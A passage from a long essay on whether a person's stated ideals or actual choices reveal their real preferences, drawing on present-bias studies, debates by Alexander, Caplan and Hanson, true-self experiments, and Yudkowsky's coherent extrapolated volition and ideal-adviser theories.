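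Other studies point in the same direction. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated an average β of 0.938 for money, after correcting for researchers' tendency to report the more striking results. For other rewards the average was 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for things people consume.

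If we apply these averages to the film example, a β of 0.938 makes the serious film worth about 5.7 on the night and the light one about 4.9, so the person keeps to her plan. With a β of 0.75, both films are worth 4.75 and she has no preference. An average person choosing between sums of money would abandon a plan only if the immediate loss exceeded about 94% of the later gain. For food or entertainment, the figure is about 75%.

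Money may be different because people rarely enjoy it at the moment they receive it. Someone who gets a $20 voucher tonight can spend it next month, but a hungry person who gets a chocolate bar eats it straight away.

Some experiments may also make present bias look weaker than it is. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers split 30 to 50 minutes of dull tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when workers knew their choice would take effect. People find it easier to resist a temptation they may never face, and researchers often ask for many choices but carry out only one, picked at random.

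Sometimes a plan differs from the later choice, and the plan seems to be wrong. Read and Loewenstein (1995) found in *Diversification Bias* that people who choose several things at once for later pick more variety than people who choose each one just before consuming it. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people may overestimate how quickly they will tire of a favourite snack. If so, a better-informed planner would have ordered more of the favourite, and her idealised preference would match what she chooses on the day.

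The largest gaps appear when people have a strong bodily desire that they can satisfy immediately. In an experiment that Laibson helped to run, 60% of very thirsty people chose some juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by 20 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount.

The gap may also be large when doing the right thing means giving something up for someone else. In Danziger's experiment, the advisers all recommended volunteering, but most of the students asked to give their own time declined. The advisers and the students were different people, so the experiment doesn't show anyone breaking a plan. Ruth's visit to her father has both features, since the cold car and the sofa are immediate and much of the benefit goes to him. She is therefore likely to fall further short of her plans for her evenings than of her plans for saving or renting films.

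## Whether the ideal or the choice is the real preference

Suppose Ruth plans to visit her father on four evenings over two weeks and goes on one. People can agree on this and still disagree about what she wants. One friend might say she really wants to visit but her will is weak. A more cynical friend might say she wants to stay in, and talks about visiting because it makes her sound like a good daughter. Someone else might reply that the two friends agree on all the facts and have only taken different sides. A philosopher might add that Ruth is not a single agent with a single set of wants, so nothing could settle which of her wants is real.

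### Weak will or a good impression

The blogger Scott Alexander (2009), in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, calls the weak-will account the Naive Theory but ends up defending it. The best evidence for it is what people do when nobody is watching. Alexander had tried to beat his procrastination without telling anyone he was trying. He also points out that dieters don't get out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or they feel guilty when they do.

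The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Alexander quotes, suspects that much talk about self-control is social desirability bias, the tendency to say whatever sounds good. Caplan's example is a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. People feel some pity for him if he says he was a fool, but they are horrified if he says he likes whiskey better than his family. He can go on drinking either way, so he has good reason to claim he wants to stop.

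Caplan also cites the lack of interest in StickK, a website where people stake money on keeping a resolution. Alexander replies that whatever makes people break a resolution when the time comes could also stop them from signing up, so low demand doesn't support Caplan's view. Timing may matter a little, since the workers in the wage experiment were more willing to commit themselves the evening before than just before work started.

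Commenters on Alexander's post discuss another of Caplan's tests, whether a person could stop a behaviour if someone held a gun to his head. Most drinkers could stop drinking, so in Caplan's view they drink because they prefer to. One commenter answers that a person with a broken foot could also climb the stairs at gunpoint. The test shows what people can do when the alternative is bad enough, but not whether they are content with what they do when no one threatens them.

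If people's ideals were always their real preferences, we might expect them to feel better after resisting a temptation than after giving in. Kokkoris, Hoelzl and Alós-Ferrer (2019) tested this in *True to which self?*, with 3,264 participants in eleven studies. They found that the more people relied on reason rather than feelings to make decisions, the more satisfied they were with resisting. The weak-will account may therefore describe some people better than others.

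### Whether orderly lapses show that an ideal is insincere

Robin Hanson's *Toward Honest Ideals* makes a more detailed case for the self-presentation explanation. It lists sixteen conditions under which people probably favour their ideals more, including when they are talking rather than acting, when acting on the ideals requires little sacrifice, and when other people can see, remember and reward what they do. Hanson thinks this pattern looks less like random distraction than like "a detailed and consistent plan" to balance a good image against the sacrifices it requires. If a company followed its environmental principles only when the good publicity outweighed the lost profit, we would call those principles a public relations strategy, even if its spokespeople believed every word and nobody in the company knew the whole plan.

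Several of these conditions would also hold for someone with a sincere ideal and a weak will, because weakness of will follows patterns too. Present bias alone predicts that people will follow their ideals more closely when they are only talking, when the choice is far off, and when acting is easy. Giving up an ideal when it becomes harder to follow is even weaker evidence of insincerity, since people will give up almost anything they want if it becomes hard enough to get. A shopper who stops buying strawberries when the price doubles may still love them.

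More than half of Hanson's conditions concern an audience, and these are harder for the weak-will account to explain. But they don't show that people care only about image. Suppose Ruth's sister sometimes hears about the visits, and there are two possible versions of Ruth. One cares only about her image, and gets 5 units of benefit if her sister hears and none otherwise. The other gets 3 units from seeing her father and 2 more if her sister hears. For both, the drive subtracts 2 units on a mild evening and 4 on a cold one.

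| Evening | Cares only about her image | Cares about her father too |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, sister will hear | 5 − 2 = 3, goes | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, goes |
| Cold, sister will hear | 5 − 4 = 1, goes | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, goes |
| Mild, sister won't hear | 0 − 2 = −2, stays in | 3 − 2 = 1, goes |
| Cold, sister won't hear | 0 − 4 = −4, stays in | 3 − 4 = −1, stays in |

Both versions of Ruth visit more often when her sister will hear about it. They behave differently only on a mild evening when her sister won't hear about it. To establish that an ideal is only for show, we would need to find that people drop it even when it is easy to follow and nobody else will know.

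Hanson quotes a study in which romantic motives made women more helpful in public but not in private. The extra help looks like self-presentation, but the study gives no reason to think that any help the women already gave in private was also for show.

Hanson could answer that people present themselves best when they believe what they say, so they keep up their ideals in private too. A later post, *More On Evolved Values*, compares the conscious mind to a press secretary for the rest of the mind, with values "designed less to guide decisions, and more to make good impressions". Hanson's answer would make the theory much harder to test, because it would then fit both people who keep up their ideals in private and people who neglect them.

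Hanson predicts that the gap between people's declared values and their actions will shrink when others can monitor them more closely. But people also seek an audience because they care about a goal. In the discussion of Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010), one commenter describes telling others about a project to feel more motivated and to avoid looking bad later, using the wish to impress people to get the work done.

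The objections do not refute Hanson's more modest claim that people are mistaken about how much their wants depend on context. Ruth may sincerely but wrongly believe that she would visit just as often if her sister never heard about it.

### Two descriptions of the same facts

Alexander once found the cynical account plausible, but came to think that it describes the same facts as the Naive Theory. When he puts off studying, he never catches himself thinking that he prefers browsing the internet and will fool everyone into believing otherwise. So the cynic has to say that the preference for browsing is unconscious and that the conscious mind believes its own excuses. Both accounts then agree that the conscious mind determines what a person says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. In the drinker's case, the Naive Theory is that the unconscious mind hijacks his actions, and the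 cynical account is that the conscious mind hijacks his thoughts. Alexander concludes that the two accounts differ only over which part of the mind to call real and sympathise with.

This argument works against a cynic who thinks people deceive themselves. Caplan's claim is different, because his drinker seems to know that he prefers whiskey. If the drinker stops trying to resist whenever he is alone, the cynic is probably right about him. People who accept self-deception may still disagree about why we have ideals, and so about whether a person's ideals would change if her friends admired something else. Alexander calls it a "classic finding" that people fool themselves in order to fool others, but a commenter objects that it is a hypothesis with little evidence.

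Whether we treat the ideal or the choice as the real preference can have political consequences. Alexander imagines a wealthy liberal who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her SUV. We could see her as an environmentalist with a bad habit, or as someone who likes big cars and opinions that make her look good. One commenter argues that she may not be in conflict, because her car makes no noticeable difference to the environment and she may want a rule that binds everyone, herself included. Some gaps between ideals and choices disappear when we state the ideal precisely.

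Alexander sides with the conscious mind because he thinks only it has experiences, can be rational and is informed by morality. Hanson objected in the comments that this assumes the answer, since the conscious mind is the only source for the claim that its own reason and morals are superior. Alexander replied that one could dismiss any judgement this way, including that creationists are wrong about evolution. He also gave examples of his unconscious mind's mistakes. It makes him flee haunted houses although he doesn't believe in ghosts, and it values the life of a photogenic American above that of a starving Ethiopian.

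Hanson answered that evidence of one side's mistakes can't show that the other does better. That seems right, because people also reason their way to foolish and cruel conclusions. Hanson wanted the conscious and unconscious minds to compromise and make peace, and did not claim that the unconscious mind is right and the conscious mind wrong.

In the same exchange, Alexander defined his conscious self partly by what he believes he would do with infinite willpower. That is already an idealised preference, since it assumes self-control he doesn't have. But more willpower can't correct a mistaken ideal. With infinite willpower, Ruth would finish every long novel on her shelf, including those she only talked herself into wanting.

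In 2011 Alexander offered a stronger defence, which distinguishes urges from preferences. He imagines being on a diet and tempted by a cookie in front of him. If there were no cookie, he would feel no urge to press a button that sent one from the shop straight to his stomach. He would gladly press another button to remove the temptation. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, and would avoid a button that removed the wish. Alexander concludes that the boy has a preference, while the dieter has only a tendency that appears when a cookie is nearby, and that we cannot make a deal with such a tendency.

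The buttons are a useful test, but the results don't always favour the conscious mind. Ruth might gladly lose her urge to check her phone, but she would presumably refuse to lose her wish to rest or to hear from her friends, and those wishes also keep her on the sofa. She might even be relieved to lose her wish to read long novels. The test therefore applies to each desire separately, and Ruth may choose to keep some of her near-mode desires and give up one of her ideals.

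Hanson could also object that Ruth's conscious mind decides which buttons to press. Alexander admitted in 2011 that he was speaking for the conscious side. He also conceded that its preferences can have little to do with daily life. For example, someone may believe that helping others matters most but give away much less than half of their income.

### If there is no single agent

One commenter on Alexander's 2009 post rejects both accounts. The commenter argues that the drinker wants to drink and also wants people not to think he prefers drinking to his family. He says one thing and does another because that is the best compromise his brain has found. Talking and drinking are both things he does, so neither is better evidence of what he wants.

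Other writers divide the person as well as the person's wants. The philosopher Luke Roelofs distinguishes a persona, which emerges from mental processes, from the substrate beneath it. In Roelofs's *You are both one self and many selves*, several personas can conflict within one person, but the substrate in which they conflict remains unified. Roelofs thinks we should let the personas coexist democratically.

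Alexander's 2010 post treated the conscious and unconscious minds as separate agents, and readers raised objections that seem fair. One had never felt divided, and thought that acting against one's better judgement showed only that people are sometimes conflicted. Another accepted that some mental processes are unconscious, but not that they form a second mind with coherent goals and sophisticated plans. Alexander admitted that the model looked crazy, but he knew of no other that tried to explain mental conflict comprehensively.

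We can stop asking which preference is real and still not know what to do for Ruth. If she is one agent with several wants, all of them are real and we have to decide how much each should count. If she is several agents, each has its own preferences and we have to decide which one to help.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, invented a toy agent to show how hard it can be to tell whether the ideal or the choice is the real preference. He meant it as a test for anyone who proposes to extract or extrapolate human preferences, as CEV would. One part of the agent, the "master", stands for the unconscious mind. It has fixed goals (health, sex, status and power) but can't act directly. The other part, the "slave", stands for the conscious mind and controls everything the agent says and does. It seeks pleasure, avoids pain and pursues any other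 values the unconscious part has given it. The unconscious part steers the conscious part without its knowledge, by handing out pleasure and pain and by rewriting those values.

For example, the unconscious part might make the agent obsessed with number theory so that the agent gains status as a mathematician. The agent then says, and believes, that it loves mathematics for its own sake. If circumstances change, it may suddenly feel that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics and philanthropy. It can honestly say it wants power only to help others, then lose interest in helping once it has power.

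Wei Dai considers three rules for extracting this agent's preferences. One is to treat the agent as a single individual whose real goals are health, sex, status and power. Its love of mathematics and its altruism are then only means to those goals, like the goal of a subroutine in a larger program. This rule gives a stable answer, roughly the one Hanson's company analogy would suggest. But it leaves out everything the agent sincerely says it cares about and, if only the conscious part has experiences, the only part that can be glad or sorry about the result.

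We could instead take only the conscious part's preferences, as Alexander would. We would then extract pleasure, the avoidance of pain and whatever else the conscious part values at the moment. But the answer depends on when we ask. We may get number theory this year and philanthropy next year. Wei Dai thinks this element of chance "seems wrong".

A commenter disagrees, because chance also affects whom people fall in love with, and they love the person no less for it. Another worries about fixing anyone's values at a particular moment, since a young boy treated this way might want sweets and video games forever and never stop thinking that girls are icky. Someone replying to that comment is glad to have outgrown such values but says that losing them was a disaster "tantamount to death" for the child they had been fifteen years earlier.

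The remaining rule is to compromise between the two parts. Wei Dai attributes it to Hanson but says he doesn't understand the reasons for it. It is also hard to apply. Suppose a career in mathematics is worth 10 units to the conscious part and 3 to the unconscious part, while a career in politics is worth 4 and 8 respectively.

mathematics: 10 + 3 = 13

politics: 4 + 8 = 12

Mathematics wins narrowly. But if we count each of the unconscious part's units twice, politics wins by 20 to 16, and the model gives no way to compare the two parts' units. The unconscious part could also rewrite the conscious part's values before we ask. Both parts would then want politics, and the compromise would give the unconscious part everything it wanted.

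Hanson replied that a compromise would bring the conscious part's values closer to the unconscious part's, so that they needed less adjustment. This would reduce the conflict, but it would also reduce the agent's hypocrisy, which helps persuade others to associate with the agent. Wei Dai then asked whether the conscious part should still respect the unconscious part's preferences if it could take over completely, for example by building a powerful AI. Hanson found this hard to imagine without redesigning the whole human mind, and hardly knew where to begin.

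Yudkowsky thought the model gave the unconscious part too much credit. He compared people to slaves whose masters are dead, since evolution shaped our urges but nothing with coherent goals now directs them. He felt no obligation to treat those urges as a separate person. Another commenter noted that if an unconscious part could switch off pain whenever pain didn't serve its goals, torture wouldn't hurt. These are good reasons to doubt that our minds contain an unconscious part that pursues its own goals. They matter less to Wei Dai's question, because a procedure for extracting preferences has to settle whose preferences to extract even in a case as simple as this model.

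More information might not settle which preference is real either. A commenter asked what would happen if someone told the agent's conscious part about its unconscious part and asked it what to do. Wei Dai replied that he didn't know. The agent might be disgusted to learn that a desire for status lay behind its love of number theory, or it might not mind and carry on as before.

### Which self observers call real

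Alexander suspected that economists side with people's choices because choices drive the economy, and that philosophers are more likely to side with conscious thought. Experiments suggest that many people take neither side consistently and tend to pick whichever desire or belief they approve of.

Psychologists call the most essential part of a person the "true self". The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes the philosopher Joshua Knobe on Mark Pierpont, whose attraction to men conflicted with his belief that homosexuality is wrong. Knobe argues that people decide which side is the real Pierpont based on whether they think a gay life is valuable. The critic Noah Millman replies that the real Pierpont is the one in conflict, because both the desire and the repression come from him.

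Newman, Bloom and Knobe tested Knobe's idea with stories about two men. One was attracted to men but believed on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. The other felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but believed on reflection that it was acceptable. Liberals tended to say that only the accepting belief was part of a man's true self, and conservatives tended to say that only the disapproving one was. Neither group consistently sided with reflection or with feeling.

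*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes those results and also reports a similar pattern in judgments about weakness of will. Some of the 139 participants read about an assassin who resolves to give up killing but is tempted by the money and kills again. Others read about an assassin who resolves to go on killing but is swayed by the feeling that it is wrong and looks for peaceful work. The remaining participants read matching stories about a robber. On a scale from 1 to 9, agreement that the man showed weakness of will averaged 5.73 when he returned to crime and 2.74 when he gave it up. He broke a resolution in both cases, so people apparently don't use "weakness of will" simply to mean failing to act on a resolution.

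Another of their stories, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, poses a difficulty for Alexander. Jim believes that he ought to favour his own race, but sometimes feels drawn towards racial equality and wishes that he didn't. If we always side with the conscious mind, we have to say that Jim's racism is his real preference, despite his attraction to equality. In a matching story, Jim believes in equality but feels drawn towards discrimination. The 54 student participants were more willing to say that Jim valued what he felt drawn to when it was equality than when it was discrimination.

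Newman and colleagues attribute these results to a widespread belief that everyone is good deep down. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Participants mostly disagreed that killing or stealing went against the man's true self, with an average rating of 3.42 out of 9. In a later experiment, the researchers told some people that a man was good at heart and others that he was evil at heart. This had little effect on their judgements of his weakness of will (d = 0.16) or of what he valued (d = 0.10).

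The basic pattern has held up in a much larger sample. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of Newman, Bloom and Knobe's studies with 803 Americans, though not the one that set belief against desire. When a character in a story changed, participants attributed the change to his or her true self 68% of the time if it was for the better and 54% of the time if it was for the worse. The pattern didn't hold for every story. More participants saw the true self in a boss who had changed for the worse than in one who had improved.

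Politics made a clearer difference. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much each change revealed the person's true self. Some changes suited liberal values, such as coming to support the environment, and others suited conservative ones, such as becoming patriotic.

| Participants | Average rating for liberal changes | Average rating for conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
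| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

People don't seem to notice that they answer in this way. *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports a survey that asked participants, in general terms, what reveals a person's true preference in a moral decision. Of these, 56% chose gut instinct, 30% chose careful thought, and only 11.5% chose whatever is good or right. In *Deciding to be Authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo also found that people link authenticity with intuition.

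People answer differently when they judge particular cases. *The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults. In one, participants read about someone whose gut favoured an act and whose head opposed it, or the reverse, and judged whether the person truly preferred to do it. People gave the gut slightly more weight than the head (d = 0.18), but whether the act was wrong, like stealing a sandwich, or harmless, like buying one, mattered far more (d = 0.91). When the gut favoured the wrong act, 51% said the head revealed the true preference and 15% said the gut did. When the head favoured the wrong act, 46% chose the gut and 15% chose the head.

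In these experiments, Democrats and Republicans read about people torn over questions such as abortion and gun control. Each group leaned slightly towards thinking that these people truly preferred its own side's answer (d = 0.20). The effect was smaller than in Lee and Feldman's experiments, so the strength of the bias probably depends on how researchers ask the question.

This gives us reason to distrust a strong feeling that someone's ideal, or their choice, shows who they really are. A friend who thinks that daughters should look after their fathers will probably see the Ruth in the car as the real one, while a friend who thinks she works too hard may see the Ruth on the sofa that way. The question may still have an answer, since people can also give biased answers to questions of fact.

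Ruth is unlikely to be a neutral judge either. In the sandwich experiment, participants were even less willing to accept a wrong act as a true preference when they imagined themselves in the story. If Ruth thinks it would be wrong to neglect her father, we should expect her to say that deep down she wants to visit him, whether or not she really wants to.

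## How a preference is idealised, step by step

If we can't decide whether Ruth's plan or her choice shows what she really wants, we can ask what she would want if she knew more or thought harder. To answer, we need a description of Ruth as she is, a list of changes to make to her, and a way to infer her wants from the result. Procedures for idealising preferences differ mainly in which changes they make.

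CEV starts from an unusually full description of a person. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a complete readout of the person's brain, or an approximate model of their mind, along with everything else the AI knows. The AI tries to estimate what would happen if someone improved the person's mind directly, for example by adding knowledge, having them think for a year, or letting them grow up for another fifty years. The result is the person's "volition". If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the AI knows the diamond is in box B, Fred's volition is to get box B.

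Yudkowsky points out that we could replace Fred with a potted plant and call the waving of its leaves his extrapolated wishes, so every change made in an extrapolation needs a justification. In the example of the boxes, several justifications support changing Fred's choice to box B. He would be disappointed by box A, he would look back and wish he had chosen box B, and he asked for box A only because he thought it held the diamond. In harder cases, these justifications can support different choices.

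### Knowing more and thinking faster

CEV's first clause covers what we would want if we "knew more". A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky, describes how an AI might apply it. In its example, a woman is about to drink a glass of bleach that she believes is water. An accurate model of her would predict that she drinks it, so the AI separates the model into her beliefs and the things she values for their own sake, replaces her beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. The model then predicts that she refuses the glass.

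We can do the same with Ruth's sums. As before, the drive to her father's costs her 4 units of effort and the visit is worth 6. Suppose she thinks there is only an even chance that he will still be awake when she arrives:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

She stays in. In fact he never goes to bed before ten, so the AI replaces the ½ with 1:

−4 + (1 × 6) = +2

Now she goes. She wants the same things as before, so the new fact has only corrected her means.

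The first of these sums is the same as the one in which present bias kept Ruth on the sofa. There, the ½ was the weight she gave to anything later, and she already knew that her father would be up. If present bias is her problem, the extra fact changes nothing. An AI could tell which kind of ½ it was dealing with from a model of her mind, but not from a record of what she does on Tuesdays alone.

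Even with a model of her mind, the AI might struggle to separate her values from her beliefs. The comment concedes that a model good enough to predict human choices would be very messy, and that consistent values would be hard to get out of it.

Knowledge can also change what a person ultimately wants, depending on how they take it in. A heroin addict thinks heroin is an excellent idea, and someone who fully felt the addict's craving might come to agree. The commenter doesn't want an AI to treat that craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather it evaluated the addict's life by the values he himself holds now. This protects his present values, but it could also rule out changes he would later be glad of, such as learning to love something he now finds dull.

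The next clause is "thought faster", which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. You might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, you would prefer a simpler method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Ruth might realise that she could call on her father on her way home from work, before she has sat down. If this costs her only 2 units of effort, then even with her present bias the sum is

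−2 + (½ × 6) = +1

and she goes. Better planning has got round her lack of self-control without curing it.

In the steps so far, more thought has only improved the means, but it can also change a person's ends. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes this step as considering more arguments. Its example is someone who wants revenge on the Capulets and gives up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The talk has changed his ends if he wanted revenge for its own sake.

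These two clauses can draw on either mode. The desires for the diamond and the banana are near-mode, and the facts that help satisfy them are concrete. An argument about revenge and civilisation is far-mode, even when it bears on what someone does tonight.

### Becoming the people we wished we were

The third clause, which covers what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were", brings in Ruth's stated ideals. Yudkowsky explains it with two versions of an example in which Fred wants to kill Steve. In the simpler version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes murder is wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't think killing Steve would count as helping Fred.

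In the harder version, Fred gives public-spirited reasons for killing Steve but actually hates him. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds the hatred, but also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. The AI then predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. Finally, it models a Fred with less hatred, who wants nothing to do with the killing. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

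He compares the regret Fred would feel after losing his hatred with the regret he would feel on learning that the diamond was in box B. He suspects that we would think of the two in the same way if people routinely altered their own minds. But Fred wants the diamond both before and after he learns where it is. In Steve's case, it is a Fred with different feelings who would feel the regret, and a Fred with even more hatred might regret having let Steve live. The reason to listen to the gentler Fred is that the actual Fred already wishes to be like him.

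This makes the clause only as good as the ideals people start with. The idealised version of someone who sincerely wished to be more ruthless would be more ruthless. Yudkowsky guessed that most people have some wish to be better, but he called his grounds for saying so "worthless reasoning".

Ruth wishes that her phone tempted her less, that she were a more attentive daughter and that she read long novels. If the AI tests these wishes as it tested Fred's, the wish to read long novels may fade once she sees that she only admires them because her friends do. The wish about her phone may well last. Removing her present bias then raises the value of a visit at seven from −1 to +2, so she goes. That step changes how much weight she gives to the present, but not what she wants for its own sake. If she also wishes she didn't enjoy watching strangers humiliate one another, the same clause removes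 something she wanted for its own sake.

The material here is mostly far-mode, because people describe who they wish to be in general terms. If Hanson is right that we hold some of our ideals to make a good impression, the AI would need to tell those ideals apart from the ones we would keep. Testing whether a wish would last might help, but an ideal held for show could also last as long as there was someone to impress.

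Arbital's version relies less on stated ideals. It replaces the clause about the people we wish we were with greater self-knowledge and, "to some degree", greater self-control. For example, someone who wants to ban green shoes and thinks his motive is kindness might change his mind if he saw a printout of his own bitterness towards people who wear them. Self-knowledge might also lead Fred to spare Steve, even if he hated him just as much. Fred already believes that hatred is no reason to kill, so seeing that hatred is his reason might be enough. Self-control is more difficult, and Arbital acknowledges that it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Alexander and Hanson disagreed about this question.

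### Growing up together and choosing what counts

The fourth clause, "had grown up farther together", is there because people don't form their values alone. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model how people would influence one another, partly because other people can make us kinder. They can also make us worse, so the AI might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

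This clause can change a person's ends more than the earlier clauses can. Over fifty years, Ruth's friends might lose interest in long novels and take up choral singing, and she might come to love singing for its own sake. Some of the influence would come from far-mode talk about how to live, and some from near-mode experience, such as a good evening with a neighbour. Ruth's present wants don't determine which friends she would meet.

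Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", people decide which of their desires the AI should take into account. The clause comes late in the list, but Yudkowsky says this decision is evaluated earlier. The AI determines whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it determines what that volition is. Ruth might leave out her urge to check her phone, and perhaps her wish to impress her sister. She could therefore remove an end before the AI had told her any new facts. Her decision would also be a far-mode judgement about herself, and people tend to count the desires they approve of as their real ones.

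The other parts of Yudkowsky's formula concern agreement between people, choices that humanity has yet to make, and the AI's freedom to rewrite the procedure.

When a reader asked whether the AI should favour the wishes of unusually wise people, Yudkowsky replied that it can recognise wisdom only through people's existing judgements of it. Defining wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser is circular, but we can ask what we would call wisdom if we knew more and thought faster, improve ourselves by that standard, and ask again. Each round builds on the last, so the result depends on the starting point and moves further from anything the original person would recognise.

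### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky knew that this procedure might not produce one clear answer, and he proposed three rough measures of the problem. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Suppose the AI extrapolates Ruth a hundred times, varying the order in which she meets new books and arguments. She visits her father in 70 runs, reads in 20 and keeps her phone in 10. Her volition for Tuesday evening has a lot of spread, although all hundred versions may want to stay on good terms with him. Becoming the person you wish you were can increase spread if you aren't sure who that is, but it can also reduce spread. In Yudkowsky's example, you can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia.

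Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition. You might not want a banana if you got one, but you might complain if you didn't. Ruth's volition would be muddled if she resented every evening she spent at her father's and felt guilty about every evening she spent elsewhere.

Arbital adds the case of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but we could still help her by letting her choose from all three at once, or by telling her that her preferences are circular and seeing what she asks for.

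Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps towards it were. It is unrelated to psychological distance in construal level theory. Yudkowsky calls the person's actual decision "ground zero" and distinguishes three grades of distance beyond it.

| Distance | How the present person would take it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Agrees readily once someone explains | Fred wants box B |
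| Medium | Needs long education and argument, after which it seems obvious | Fred doesn't want to kill Steve |
| Long | Can't make sense of it at all | Future selves value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't follow |

Distance is separate from how much a person's volition differs from her choice. The woman with the glass of bleach would reverse her choice completely, but the distance is short because one sentence would persuade her. An extrapolated Ruth might endorse the evening on her phone for reasons the actual Ruth could not understand. Her volition would then match her choice, but the distance would be long.

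Spread and distance often increase together. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks how Fred would want someone to program a safe one. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and slight differences in his history would lead him to write different programs. But some of his present wishes still apply. He wouldn't want a machine to cover the solar system in paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

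### Asking an ideal adviser

Moral philosophers proposed similar procedures before CEV. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at the right moments. Suppose Ruth vividly pictured how she would feel at ten o'clock each time she reached for her phone. If her urge to check it faded, Brandt would call the urge irrational. His test could therefore remove one of a person's ends, and it would do so through near-mode thinking, because it relies on vivid detail rather than general ideals.

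Railton drew on Brandt's work but asked what a fully informed version of a person would want to want if he were in that person's place. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of him, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids and what would happen if he went without them. Lonnie-Plus concludes that in Lonnie's place he would want to want clear fluids. Lonnie already wanted to settle his stomach, so this corrects his choice of means.

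Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's place because an adviser who knows everything may have different needs, as with Ruth's unread novels. A theory that treated the adviser's own wants as the actual person's would overlook that the improvement itself changes what the person needs. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* calls this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy.

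The philosopher Michael Smith used the same approach in a theory of reasons for action. One of his examples is a squash player who has lost badly and is so angry that he might hit his opponent if he got close to him. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court.

An ideal adviser therefore has to take Ruth's weaknesses into account. Ruth-Plus may have perfect self-control and would happily go out at seven, but she knows that Ruth won't. She would probably advise Ruth to call on her father on the way home. In CEV, the AI could give Ruth the self-control she wishes for and then ask what she wants, which might produce a different plan for the evening.

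Railton gives the adviser better knowledge and reasoning but leaves the adviser's character alone, so Ruth's ends change only if knowledge changes them. Smith also expects a fully rational person to make her desires fit together, which may require her to drop some ends and acquire others.

Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, warns that satisfying the preferences of your perfectly rational self might leave your actual self indifferent, or even deeply upset. Asking the ideal self for advice suited to the actual person is supposed to avoid this, but Railton admits that an adviser may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside, and compares the problem to an instrument that disturbs what it measures.

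Sobel also worries that an adviser who had known a far better life might think the actual person so limited that she would be better off dead. The commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies that the improved mind should have an accurate model of how the actual person experiences her life, and should not treat that life as a loss compared with its own. This would stop Ruth-Plus from mistaking her own boredom for Ruth's, but it would not be enough for her to judge how much Ruth's pleasures are worth if she no longer cares about such pleasures.

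### Purified preferences

Behavioural economists have the more modest aim of judging whether a policy makes people better off even though people's choices are inconsistent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Other students, who already had the mug and could sell it, typically valued it at $7.12. It is hard to see why owning the mug should more than double its value, but that doesn't show which price was wrong.

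Many behavioural economists respond by "purifying" preferences, which means treating such inconsistencies as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, ask what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their list overlaps with CEV's first two clauses and part of the third, but it doesn't include a better character or decades of growing up with other people.

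The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel work from choices alone. For each choice a person makes, they first record the options and any "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to its value. They then discard choices she made when she couldn't properly take in information or carry out her intentions. Finally, they rank one option above another only if the remaining choices agree.

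Suppose that on Sunday Ruth would choose either a call or a visit to her father over scrolling through videos, but on Tuesday she would choose only the call over scrolling. If the day is an ancillary condition, this method ranks the call above the videos but doesn't rank the visit against them. If an economist discards her Tuesday choices because she was too tired to carry out her intentions, the visit also ranks above the videos. The visit's ranking therefore depends on a judgement about Ruth's state of mind, which her choices alone can't settle.

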